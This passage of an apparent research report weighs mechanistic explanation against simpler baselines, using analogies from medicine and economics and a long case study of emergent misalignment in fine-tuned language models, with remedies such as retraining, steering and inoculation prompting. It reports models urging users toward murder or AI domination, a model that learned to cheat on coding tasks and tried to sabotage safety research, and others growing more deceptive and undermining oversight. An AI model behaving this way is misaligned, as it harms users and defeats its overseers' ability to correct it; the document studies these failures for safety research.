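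An experiment with 900 people avoids much of this dispute by controlling whether understanding could help. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex gave some chains of participants a simulated wheel. Others saw only four sliders, which had the same payoffs as the wheel's weights. A third set had sliders with scrambled payoffs, so no theory could predict a good setting. Each attempt earned up to 40 pence.

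Earnings rose along the chains by 1.3 pence per person even with scrambled payoffs, because people kept what happened to work. But chains whose sliders followed the wheel's physics earned 11 pence more per attempt. Much of that advantage may have been luck. People like to start with symmetrical settings, and a symmetrical wheel always rolls, while most lopsided ones don't.

Saral and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment without the head start from symmetry. The advantage fell to 3.9 pence (1.8 to 6.0), and most of it came from the first three people in each chain. Later participants were already close to the best settings, where a small mistake could produce a wheel that didn't roll.

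In both experiments, people who could see the wheel earned no more than people who saw only sliders. The people with sliders could learn which ones to move and in which direction, but they didn't know what the sliders stood for. In the report's terms, they had found levers without a gears-level model. This is good evidence that knowing the levers speeds up a search, and some evidence that a vague understanding of the gears adds little. None of the participants understood the gears accurately, so the experiments can't show how much an accurate understanding would have helped.

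### What happens when the wheel changes

Wentworth argued that understanding can be reused. If someone changed the weights or the slope, people might have to start their search again, but anyone who knew the equations of motion could calculate the new answer.

The second experiment by Saral and colleagues shows how much the answer can change. They doubled the mass of the right-hand weight, shortened the track, and rewarded the slowest wheel that still reached the end.

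| Best position (1 = innermost, 12 = outermost) | Top | Right | Bottom | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, fastest wheel wins | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy right weight, slowest wheel wins | 11 | 6 | 12 | 8 |

A chain that kept the old recipe would have kept building fast wheels for a task that rewarded slow ones. People who saw the wheel tended, on their first attempt, to put the extra weight on the downhill side when the task rewarded speed and on the uphill side when it rewarded slowness. People with sliders had to learn this by trial and error. So even a rough mechanistic model carried over to the new task, as Wentworth would expect, although it didn't lead to higher earnings.

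Wentworth also predicted that people would be more likely to learn how the wheel works if they had to tune many different wheels quickly. The closest test is in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025), where 1,093 people chose baits to catch fish, then left advice for the next group. Each bait kept catching the same fish in half of the groups, while in the others the baits swapped fish with every new generation.

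In the stable groups, 95.5% of the final messages mentioned bait, and only 23.6% mentioned which fish were valuable. In the changing groups, 78.7% mentioned fish, and messages were also more likely to explain which bait caught what. Change therefore favoured advice about goals and causes, but only the stable groups got better at the task over time. Roberts-Gaal and colleagues suggest that the causal advice in the changing groups was often out of date by the time anyone read it.

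A new wheel obeys the same physics, so an accurate model of the old one still applies. When each bait starts to catch a different fish, the causal links themselves change, so a detailed account of the old links misleads people. Knowing the reasons for a technique helps someone adapt it, as *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues, if those reasons still hold.

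### Inherited theories that mislead

People can keep believing a false theory after seeing evidence against it. *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 200 people worked on the Lille wheel. Forty had no theory, and the other 160 received one that was correct, misleading, or right about only one of the two properties. They then had five attempts with accurate feedback and wrote down what they believed.

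Nobody in the group without a theory arrived at either the correct theory or the misleading one. Of the people who received the correct theory, 45% ended up with it, and 30% of those who received the misleading theory still held it after testing wheels. People who read the misleading theory were about as willing to change their first wheel as people who read the correct one.

Everyone tried about the same number of different settings, nearly five in five attempts, but the theory affected which ones they chose. Those with the misleading theory mostly built symmetrical wheels, which could never reveal the effect of the centre of mass. Similarly, a research group can run many experiments without running the one that would expose its mistake.

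The effect on performance was less alarming. On a final attempt for triple pay, people with the correct theory and people whose theory covered only inertia beat the group without a theory by the same margin. The misleading theory made no clear difference. The inertia theory was incomplete, but it included a factor people could adjust to improve performance. Similarly, the researcher in the loophole example overstated an effect and still chose the right fix.

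Derex and colleagues also describe an engineering case with more serious consequences. In early aircraft gas turbines, designers attached each blade near the inner end of its aerodynamic section. This let heat into the disc that held the blades, so they had to make the disc from heavy, expensive and less reliable steel. Almost a decade passed before anyone solved the problem by moving the attachment point further from the aerodynamic section.

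### Drugs that fixed the wrong thing

Medicine has a more serious example of a persuasive mechanism. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats by blocking sodium channels in heart cells. Many doctors prescribed them because they believed fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

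The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that belief. Its investigators first gave patients a drug and measured its effect on their heartbeats. Only patients whose extra beats the drug suppressed went on to the main trial, where chance decided whether they received the drug or a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for encainide and flecainide in 1991, after an average of ten months:

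| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause, including cardiac arrests | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths or cardiac arrests due to arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, and most of the extra deaths came from the kind of event the drugs were supposed to prevent. Researchers now think they made damaged hearts more prone to fatal rhythms by slowing electrical conduction.

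The model was right that the drugs blocked sodium channels and that this suppressed the extra beats. In Pearl's notation, doctors had good evidence on P(fewer extra beats | do(drug)). They also knew from observation that patients with fewer extra beats lived longer. They needed to know P(death | do(drug)), and they assumed that suppressing the extra beats would lower it. That doesn't follow from the evidence they had, because the extra beats may be partly a sign of a damaged heart and because the drug can affect survival in other ways.

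### Drug targets with genetic support

Only about 10% of drug programmes that reach clinical trials end in approval, but those with genetic support succeed more often. A drug has genetic support if it acts on a protein encoded by a gene, and people who carry a particular variant of that gene have a higher or lower risk of the disease. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) estimates that drug mechanisms with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. If an unsupported mechanism had an 8% chance of success, a supported one would have about a 21% chance, so most supported mechanisms would still fail.

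The pattern holds in other analyses. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that genetic support for a drug's target more than doubled the rate of approval when the responsible gene was clear. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* (2024) reports that trials that stopped early had 27% lower odds of having genetic support.

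Minikel and colleagues found that the success ratio rises with confidence that researchers have identified the right gene, but hardly depends on how strongly the variant affects the disease. Identifying the right gene matters more than knowing the size of its natural effect, since a drug can change a protein's activity much more than a common variant does.

Most of this evidence is retrospective. A 2023 review, *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, warns that the analyses did not select programmes that companies had started because of genetic data, so it remains unclear how much choosing targets this way would improve the odds of success. However, King and colleagues found that the advantage also held for later outcomes when the evidence came from single-gene diseases, which makes hindsight a less likely explanation, at least for those diseases.

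### What separates the two cases

Genetic support is more reliable mainly because it connects a change in the drug's target to the disease itself. People inherit one of each parent's two copies of a gene more or less at random, so a variant works somewhat like a small, lifelong trial of altering one protein. If lowering the protein's activity caused unexpected harm, carriers might show it. The heart drugs had no comparable evidence. The link between extra heartbeats and death came from comparing patients who differed in many other ways.

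The gene PCSK9 is a well-known success, though the 2023 review calls it an outlier. People with variants that weaken it have low LDL cholesterol and less heart disease, and drugs that block its protein reduce both. The genetic evidence covered the whole path from the protein to the disease before anyone had a drug to test.

Genetic evidence also provides rather little information about mechanism, since a variant can point to the right protein while researchers are still unsure how it contributes to the disease. The cardiologists had a more detailed account, covering channels, currents and heartbeats, but it was less reliable because nobody had intervened on its last step. The comparison therefore favours evidence about how changing one part affects the final outcome, with or without a full account of the steps in between.

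The comparison is uneven, though, because the arrhythmia trial is famous for how badly the mechanism failed, while the figure of 2.6 is an average over many drug programmes. A fair test would need a similar average for drugs chosen because they improved an intermediate measure. Some of those have worked well, such as blood pressure drugs, which prevent strokes. Genetic variants are also imperfect substitutes for trials. They don't show how a drug affects other proteins, and a lifelong change may not have the same effect as a treatment that starts at 60.

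### Models that central banks use but don't trust to forecast

Central banks use models with explicit economic structure to compare policies. The Federal Reserve, for instance, can use its FRB/US model to calculate how unemployment and inflation would respond to different interest-rate rules. Other central banks use models derived from the decisions of households and firms, partly in response to the Lucas critique. These models don't need to be the best forecasters to be used this way, and often they aren't.

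In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983), Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff compared three structural models of exchange rates with a rule that predicts no change. They gave the structural models an unfair advantage by feeding them the actual later values of variables such as interest rates and incomes. The no-change rule still had the smallest errors a year ahead:

| Exchange rate | No-change rule | Three structural models |
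|---|---|---|
| Dollar and mark | 13.0 | 15.7 to 18.9 |
| Dollar and yen | 18.3 | 18.6 to 20.4 |
| Dollar and pound | 10.0 | 13.7 to 14.6 |

The figures are root mean squared errors, roughly in per cent. A vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts several variables from their past values, also had larger errors than the no-change rule for all three currencies.

These exchange rate models were much simpler than the ones central banks now use for policy. In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (2010), Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak tested one of the newer models. It forecast inflation and growth very poorly during the calm decades before the 2008 financial crisis, but so did a statistical model and the Federal Reserve's own staff. Edge and Gürkaynak argue that accuracy in such a period is a bad way to judge a model, because successful policy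 removes the movements that a good model would have predicted.

As a simplified example, suppose inflation has predictable swings with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and surprises with a standard deviation of 1 point. If nobody acts, someone who always forecasts the average has a typical error of √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 points, while someone with the right model has an error of 1 point. If the central bank uses the right model to cancel every predictable swing, only the surprises are left, and both forecasters have an error of 1 point. The model then looks useless in the forecasting record because the bank acted on it.

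However, the poor record is not evidence for the model, because, as Edge and Gürkaynak note, a wrong model could forecast just as badly. A forecasting contest in these conditions can't show whether a model is a good guide to policy.

In *On the Future of Macroeconomic Models* (2018), Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argues that economists should use different models for different purposes. Forecasting models should produce the best forecasts, and should include theory only if it improves them. Policy models need enough structure to trace the effects of a shock or a decision, but they also have to fit how the economy has behaved, even if that makes them less theoretically pure. He reserves stricter theoretical models for clarifying ideas and small "toy" models for a first pass at a question.

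This division of labour resembles the one some alignment researchers defend. One objection is that if a model gets the path of inflation wrong when nothing unusual happens, there is no reason to trust its predictions about a policy nobody has tried. Calling it a policy model might mean that its forecasting errors no longer count against it, even though forecasting was probably the only way it would have been tested.

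The objection is strong when there is no other way to test a policy model, but economists do have other tests. They look for past changes in interest rates that came as a surprise, estimate the effects, and compare them with the model's predictions. Standard models have failed some tests of this kind. They implied that a central bank's promise about interest rates several years ahead would have an immediate effect far larger than anything economists observed, and economists have since revised them. That failure is better evidence about the models' value for policy than a poor forecast of next quarter's growth would be, because it concerns the effect of an action.

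### How alignment differs

Alignment researchers can copy an AI model, alter one part of it, and run both versions on thousands of identical tasks. Doctors and economists can't copy a patient or an economy, so alignment researchers can check the effect of a change more directly when the failure they are studying appears readily in today's models.

Alignment researchers don't have medicine's long record of which kinds of reasoning led to treatments that worked. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (2026), which applies the method of Minikel and colleagues, draws on 37,377 pairings of a drug target with a disease. The furthest stage of testing is known for each pairing, so researchers can compare those that had genetic support with those that did not. Nobody has compiled a similar record of thousands of alignment interventions, with the mechanistic model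 behind each one and how well it worked in use, so an alignment researcher who finds a mechanism convincing can't look up how often equally convincing mechanisms have failed.

AI systems change faster than human biology, which stays similar enough that genetic evidence for a drug target remains useful for decades. What was learned from an old AI model may still apply to a new one, or the same interventions may have different effects. Researchers often can't tell which until they have tested the new model.

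The hardest difference to overcome is that some AI failures can't be tested safely. The arrhythmia trial exposed a false model because its investigators could count deaths, and the drugs killed several dozen people before the investigators stopped giving them. No one can run that kind of trial on an AI system capable of escaping human control, because the outcome might be irreversible. Researchers have to measure something earlier and safer instead, such as whether a model deceives people in a staged scenario or whether a probe of its internals detects signs of deception. They can show that an intervention improves the measure, as the heart drugs improved heart rhythms, but they have to assume that improving it makes a catastrophe less likely.

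## Emergent misalignment: a missed forecast, an explanation and a remedy

Emergent misalignment is a failure that researchers can produce safely in today's AI models as often as they like. They didn't foresee it, and they explained it only after seeing it. Several remedies now work in the laboratory, so researchers can check which of them depended on the explanation.

### The finding

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for simple code, and the example answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. They released the first results in February 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in January 2026.

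After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks it had not seen. It also misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. Asked for its thoughts on humans and AI, it replied that AI should enslave humans. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. Across eight open-ended questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50% after the same training.

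Betley and colleagues then varied the training to isolate the cause:

- When the example answers contained secure code, the misbehaviour disappeared.
- When the answers were still insecure but the user had asked for flaws, for instance for a security class, it almost disappeared.
- A model trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but it didn't show the same broad misbehaviour. The model trained on insecure code still refused most such requests.

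The code was the same whether or not the user had asked for flaws, so the code alone could not be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggested that how training changes the model depends on the intent the answers seem to reveal.

Misalignment also emerged without training on code. The team told a model to be evil, had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences, and trained GPT-4o on the results without the instruction. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, most often when the questions had the same format as the training data. The effect also appeared in a base model, which has learned only to continue text. This ruled out a popular idea that the effect depends on the later training that makes a model helpful and harmless.

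### Who expected it

Owain Evans, who supervised the research, discussed the missed forecast in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview that Qureshi (2026) recorded in mid-2026. He knew of no theoretical model or conceptual argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation. His team had also run what he called "a little survey", which asked people to predict the result without revealing that the team already had it, and the respondents did not expect it. Evans didn't say how many people took part or how the team worded the questions, so the survey is weak evidence of how many researchers would have missed the result. The lack of any earlier prediction he could point to is better evidence.

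The paper's referees disagreed about how surprising its finding was. In *Nature*'s *Peer Review File*, one called the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". Another first described the observation as novel, but in the second round called the effect "readily explicable" from earlier work. A 2024 paper by Andy Arditi and colleagues had shown that a single *direction* in a network's internal activity (a pattern that researchers can strengthen or weaken) controls whether a model refuses a request. The referee therefore found it unsurprising that narrow training could switch off refusals everywhere.

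Betley and colleagues replied that their model had a different fault, since it still refused most harmful requests but gave harmful answers to harmless questions. The refusal theory would have predicted a model that complies with harmful requests, like the jailbroken model in the control. The theory seems to explain the result only if one overlooks the difference between these two failures.

### Why a narrow fault spreads

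Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given two months after the first results, offered an early explanation:

1. A well-behaved assistant would hardly ever give a beginner flawed code without a warning. A malicious assistant would do so more often.
2. Training raises the probability of the example answers. Making the assistant slightly more malicious has that effect, so every training step pushes a little in that direction.
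3. Malice confined to coding would fit the examples equally well. But all the examples show bad behaviour, so nothing in the data pushes against malice in general.

The third step explains why the general change is possible, but not why training produces it instead of a narrow one. In the 2026 interview, Evans added an argument about the characters a model has already learned from its original training text. Hardly any of them resemble an assistant that is honest about everything except Python code, while people who are bad in many ways are much more common.

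To see how the two arguments fit together, suppose an observer is unsure which of three characters is answering and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each after every insecure answer.

| Character | Probability at the start | Chance of giving an insecure answer | Probability after four insecure answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 98.9% | 5% | 1% |
| Bad at everything | 1% | 50% | 90% |
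| Bad only at code | 0.1% | 50% | 9% |

Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of each bad character relative to the good one by ten. But however many examples the observer sees, the generally bad character stays ten times as likely as the one that is bad only at code, because it started out that way and the examples fit both equally well. A network in training doesn't do this calculation, but its training data are ambiguous in the same way.

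Anna Soligo and colleagues tested whether the general solution is easier to learn. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that a model can learn the narrow fault alone if the training also penalises it for drifting from its original behaviour, but that the general solution fits the training data better and is more robust to small disturbances. The result supports the explanation, although it came a year after the discovery.

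### Looking for the bad character

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched for the bad character inside GPT-4o, whose internals they could access because they worked at OpenAI. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate directions, in this case 2.1 million.

Wang and colleagues first ranked the directions by how much more active they became after training on bad advice, and kept the top 1,000. They then added each one to the activity of the original GPT-4o to see whether the model started to misbehave. Subtracting the ten directions with the strongest effects from misaligned models reduced the misbehaviour. The team did not examine which texts made each direction active until after these trials. They named the strongest direction the "toxic persona" because quotations from morally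 dubious characters activated it. Sarcasm activated several of the others.

One proposed explanation for emergent misalignment is that a model learns to imitate many characters, including bad ones, from ordinary text. On this account, training the model on bad advice strengthens a bad character, because doing so makes the bad advice more probable, and the character's other habits become stronger too. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, provided some independent support. After OpenAI rewarded such models for incorrect answers, some wrote that they should adopt a "bad boy" persona.

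This is a gears-level model, and interventions support part of it. Adding the direction makes a previously well-behaved model misbehave, which is causal evidence about P(misbehaviour | do(direction)).

The toxic persona direction also gave an earlier warning than the behavioural test. It was noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

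But Wang and colleagues already knew which failure they were looking for and had questions that reliably provoked it. When they ranked the directions without using those questions, the toxic persona direction and three sarcastic ones still ranked among the top 100. Without a test for the bad behaviour, though, they had no way to tell which of the 100 mattered. So their method could have produced a list of candidate directions before the discovery, but it would not have forecast the result.

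### Retraining on good examples

The simplest remedy is more training. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, its rate of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, although it had nothing to do with code. On a broader set of tests, all the bad behaviours became less common, but some stayed above their original level.

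This retraining remedy didn't depend on the explanation. It didn't use the toxic persona direction, so someone who had never looked inside the network could have tried it and measured the result. The control with secure code had already suggested that good examples do no harm.

The explanation helps show why the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. In the invented example, suppose the observer sees two good answers about health. The good character and the code-only villain are each ten times as likely as the general villain to give each answer. The probability of the general villain then falls from 90% to 8%, but the probability of the code-only villain rises to 83%. A developer who tested only general questions would conclude that the problem was gone, even though the model still wrote insecure code.

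### Steering along a direction

Steering weakens a direction while the model is running, without retraining it. This requires knowing which direction to weaken, so researchers had to look inside the network before they could apply the remedy. Wang and colleagues chose their directions by trial and arrived at the explanation about characters only afterwards, when they interpreted those directions. They began with a much looser hypothesis, that a few directions might control a broad change in behaviour, as earlier research had found for refusals.

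Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different bad datasets end up with very similar misalignment directions. If this were always true, developers could find the direction once and use it as a general safeguard. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues tested the idea on more varied data. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. In the open model Olmo, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code.

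They then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice:

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| The model's own | 1.3% |
| The one from the insecure-code model | 15.3% |

Using the model's own direction removed about 70% of the misbehaviour, while using the borrowed direction more than tripled it. A developer who trusted the original account enough to skip the test would have made the model worse. In this case, a single measurement was enough to reveal the mistake.

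### Asking for the bad behaviour

The third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, is for developers who have to train on flawed data. They add an instruction to the training examples telling the model to produce the flaw, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French. A GPT-4.1 model trained on this mixture answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the Spanish training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered only in French once the instruction was removed.

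For emergent misalignment, they used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour that three datasets cause. One contained insecure code, and another contained answers that cheat to get a high score. The third only expressed unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, but training on it also causes some emergent misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behaviour from each dataset.

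Tan and colleagues think the instruction works because it makes the bad answers less surprising, so training does less to change the model as a whole. In the invented example, a good assistant told to write insecure code would do so as often as a villain. Four insecure answers would then leave the probability of the good character at 98.9%.

The researchers tested the explanation in several ways. An instruction of similar length and wording that didn't mention the flaw failed to protect the model. In another experiment, they taught a small model that an invented character called Alice answers in capitals and another called Bob answers in Spanish. An instruction that relied on this association worked only after the model had learned it. Both results suggest that the instruction has to bring out the unwanted trait.

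An early form of the remedy came before the explanation. Betley and colleagues ran a control in which users asked for insecure code. This was already a form of inoculation, although they had designed it to find the cause, not to provide a remedy. It led to their idea about perceived intent. Tan and colleagues turned that into a general method, then investigated why it worked. They still describe some of their results as mysterious. For example, telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" after training can bring back the broad misbehaviour, even though that sentence never appeared in the training data. So an inoculated model may pass the usual tests and fail in other circumstances.

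The explanation later improved the remedy. A second paper with the same title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by Wichers and colleagues, includes a mathematical sketch of the mechanism. It implies that instructions that bring out the bad behaviour more strongly before training should be better at preventing it afterwards, and their experiments supported this. The explanation therefore gives developers the kind of shortlist that mechanistic models are meant to provide. They can test many instructions on the untrained model, which takes less compute than training, and then train with only the best few.

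The same idea helps identify weak inoculation prompts. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that common prompts often failed to bring out either bad advice or broad misbehaviour before training, perhaps because the models refused. The researchers wrote ten new prompts and kept the strongest, which told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

### A prediction made before the test

Afonin and colleagues asked whether bad examples in the prompt can have this effect without any training. Betley and colleagues had found no effect in GPT-4o with up to 256 examples of insecure code. Afonin and colleagues also found no effect with code, but they did find one with bad advice and common falsehoods. With 16 examples, up to 24% of a model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, although a few models gave no misaligned answers. Two examples could be enough. Gemini 3 Pro advised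 a user short of money to gamble their savings at a casino after a prompt with one myth about bullfighting and one about the brain.

They considered two explanations, that the examples might change what the model treats as harmful, or that the model might identify the harm and give the answer anyway. In 67% of the reasoning records they examined, the text before a misaligned answer contained words such as "harm", "dangerous" or "reckless". Some records described a choice between safe advice and the pattern set by the examples. This suggested a conflict between two training objectives, giving safe answers and continuing patterns in the prompt.

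If so, telling a model which objective comes first should change the rate in a predictable direction. Afonin and colleagues tested this on four models, using prompts that contained 16 common falsehoods:

| Model | No instruction | "Prioritize safety" | "Prioritize adhering to context" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
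| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0% | 15.1% |

Seven of the eight changes went in the predicted direction. The exception was Grok 4, which did not get worse when told to follow the examples. In this case, the explanation clearly came before the remedy, a two-word instruction that cut Gemini's rate by about 95%.

The test doesn't distinguish this explanation from the others very well. If the examples had made the model imitate a bad character, a reminder about safety would probably have weakened the imitation, and an order to follow the examples would have strengthened it. A developer with no theory might have tried "Prioritize safety" first. So the study shows that a mechanistic hypothesis led to a working fix, but not that the hypothesis was needed to find it.

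### How large is the effect?

The headline rates come from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected. They also wrote 48 more, which they finalized before testing. GPT-4o's rate was about 6% on those, compared with 20% on the original eight, and one referee noted that the other models' rates were around 3% or less. The team answered that they had included the additional questions to show that the effect was real, and that it hardly matters exactly how often a model tells users to harm themselves. They later added results for GPT-4.1, which had much higher rates on the same questions.

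Open models were less affected by insecure code. When Edward Turner and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Qwen model, it gave misaligned answers only about 6% of the time. They reached 40% by training it instead on bad medical, financial and sports advice. These datasets also look much more like the test, since both consist of people asking for advice in plain English, but that resemblance can't fully explain the increase. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by about half on average. The format of the training data therefore matters, but if resemblance to the test were the whole explanation, turning the code into advice should have increased misalignment.

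The automatic grading may also exaggerate the effect. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small Qwen model appeared to become misaligned even after training on several harmless, real-life datasets. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the usual grading method had wrongly counted several kinds of response as misaligned.

One referee also doubted that anyone would train a real product on insecure code. Evans replied in the 2026 interview that an Anthropic team had since found the effect in a much more realistic setting. The team trained a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, and when the team used it for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. Wang and colleagues had a weaker result with a similar set-up. Their model scored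 0% on the main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight.

These doubts are more a reason to lower estimates of the effect's size than to question its existence. The controls had nearly the same content and produced almost no misalignment, and several teams have reproduced the main result. But for most models, a forecast of "a few percent, mainly on questions that resemble the training data" would have been more accurate than it appears from the headline figures.

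### Different explanations, same fix

A remedy's success doesn't prove the explanation behind it if the remedy would also work under other explanations. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes that training on insecure code removes an AI assistant's polish and exposes the human-like text underneath. In one of its tests, a judge model rated the retrained model's answers as far more likely to be human-written than GPT-4o's. On this view, the model has lost a filter rather than acquired a bad character. But retraining on good examples should help in either case, by restoring the filter or weakening the bad character.

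Inoculation also fits more than one explanation. One of *Nature*'s referees objected to the idea that the model "perceives" deception in the training data. A stated educational purpose may simply give the model a strong harmless cue that it associates with the insecure code. That explanation would also be a reason to state in the training data that the user wants the flaw.

Li and colleagues offer an alternative to the idea that harmful training gives a model a generally bad character. They used the network's internal activity before the harmful training to measure how far 822 test questions were from the training data. The closer a question was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after training. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. They grouped the questions before calculating the correlation and reported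 the best layer of each network, and both choices make the relationship look stronger. Instructing models to be evil produced no such pattern on average, which they take as evidence against a general change of character. However, the correlations under that instruction ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another.

Both accounts can be partly right, since a bad character might appear mainly when a question resembles the training data. But someone who believes in a single bad character might test a few general questions and steer along one direction, while someone who accepts Li's account would test questions close to the training data and find a new direction for each dataset. The experiment with the borrowed direction favours the second approach.

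Besides distance, researchers can measure in advance how well a model has learned a subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial dataset with several subjects and found that misalignment spread further from those the model had already learned well. This result and Li's help researchers predict where misalignment will spread once they know that it can, but neither would have allowed anyone in 2024 to predict that training on insecure code would lead a model to praise Nazis.

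### What to learn from the surprise

Some alignment researchers say the emergent misalignment result did not change their minds, since they had long expected training to generalise in strange ways. They also think concentrating on fixing this particular failure would be a mistake, because the next one will be different.

Others think they learned something from the details. Older theories often described a misaligned AI as having alien goals that nobody could recognise, while these models behave like cartoon villains. That suggests the bad behaviour draws on characters in human writing, and it gives developers something to change, such as the data or the instructions that go with it. A third group sees nothing special about misalignment here, because they expect any trait a model has learned to spread to related subjects in the same way.

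The first group arguably made the better forecast. They predicted from past cases that something unexpected would go wrong, and they were right. Their prediction is a reason to test every newly trained model on subjects that the training did not cover, which is how a developer would catch the next such failure. But it gave no reason to add a request for insecure code to the training data. Betley and colleagues found that remedy by changing the data and observing the results, and others then extended it with the help of the theories of character and surprise.

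Evans ended his 2025 talk by asking whether researchers could predict such behaviour instead of discovering it by accident. Li's measurements make a direct test possible. A team could choose a new narrow dataset and, before training the model on it, publish a forecast of which questions will produce bad answers and how often.

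## Experiments comparing mechanistic methods with simpler ones

If knowing a network's parts helps people choose interventions, people who use that knowledge should get better results than people who don't. The useful experiments test this by giving a mechanistic method and a simpler *baseline* the same task and comparing their scores. Showing that the mechanistic method works isn't enough, because a simpler one may work too. For example, steering along a persona direction reduces emergent misalignment, but so does retraining on good examples.

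A mechanistic method can lose a comparison with a simpler one because its account of the parts is wrong, in which case a more accurate model might still win. It can also lose when its account is right, and then even a perfect model would be no help with that task. For example, someone who knows every component of a radio's volume circuit can't turn the sound down any better than someone who uses the knob.

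### Locating a fact and changing it

Language models complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing*, a method for finding the layers that carry such a fact, and ROME, which replaces the fact by changing the weights of one layer. They used tracing to choose that layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing was a good way to choose which layer to edit.

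Causal tracing has three steps:

1. Run the AI model on the normal prompt and record its internal activity.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject's name, so that it loses the answer. In one example the probability of "Seattle" drops from 92% to 0.1%.
3. Copy the recorded activity back into a few layers of the noisy run. The more of the lost probability returns, the more those layers know about the fact.

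Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then tried to replace each fact with a false one by editing different layers. If tracing showed where to intervene, edits should have worked best in the layers that carried the fact. At layer 6, which the editing method ROME edits by default, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

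Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. Always editing an early or middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose a layer for each fact.

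They suggest this happens because information builds up from layer to layer, so a strong change at one layer can override what several others contribute. Similarly, a car factory may paint its cars at the third station, but a worker at the fifth can still repaint a blue car red. Tracing and editing are also different interventions. Tracing restores a layer's activity to show what that layer carries, while an editor needs to know what would happen if the layer's weights changed.

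So tracing may have located the facts correctly without revealing a better way to edit them. It still had some use, because it also identified the last token of the subject's name as an important position in the prompt, and ROME does work better there than at other positions.

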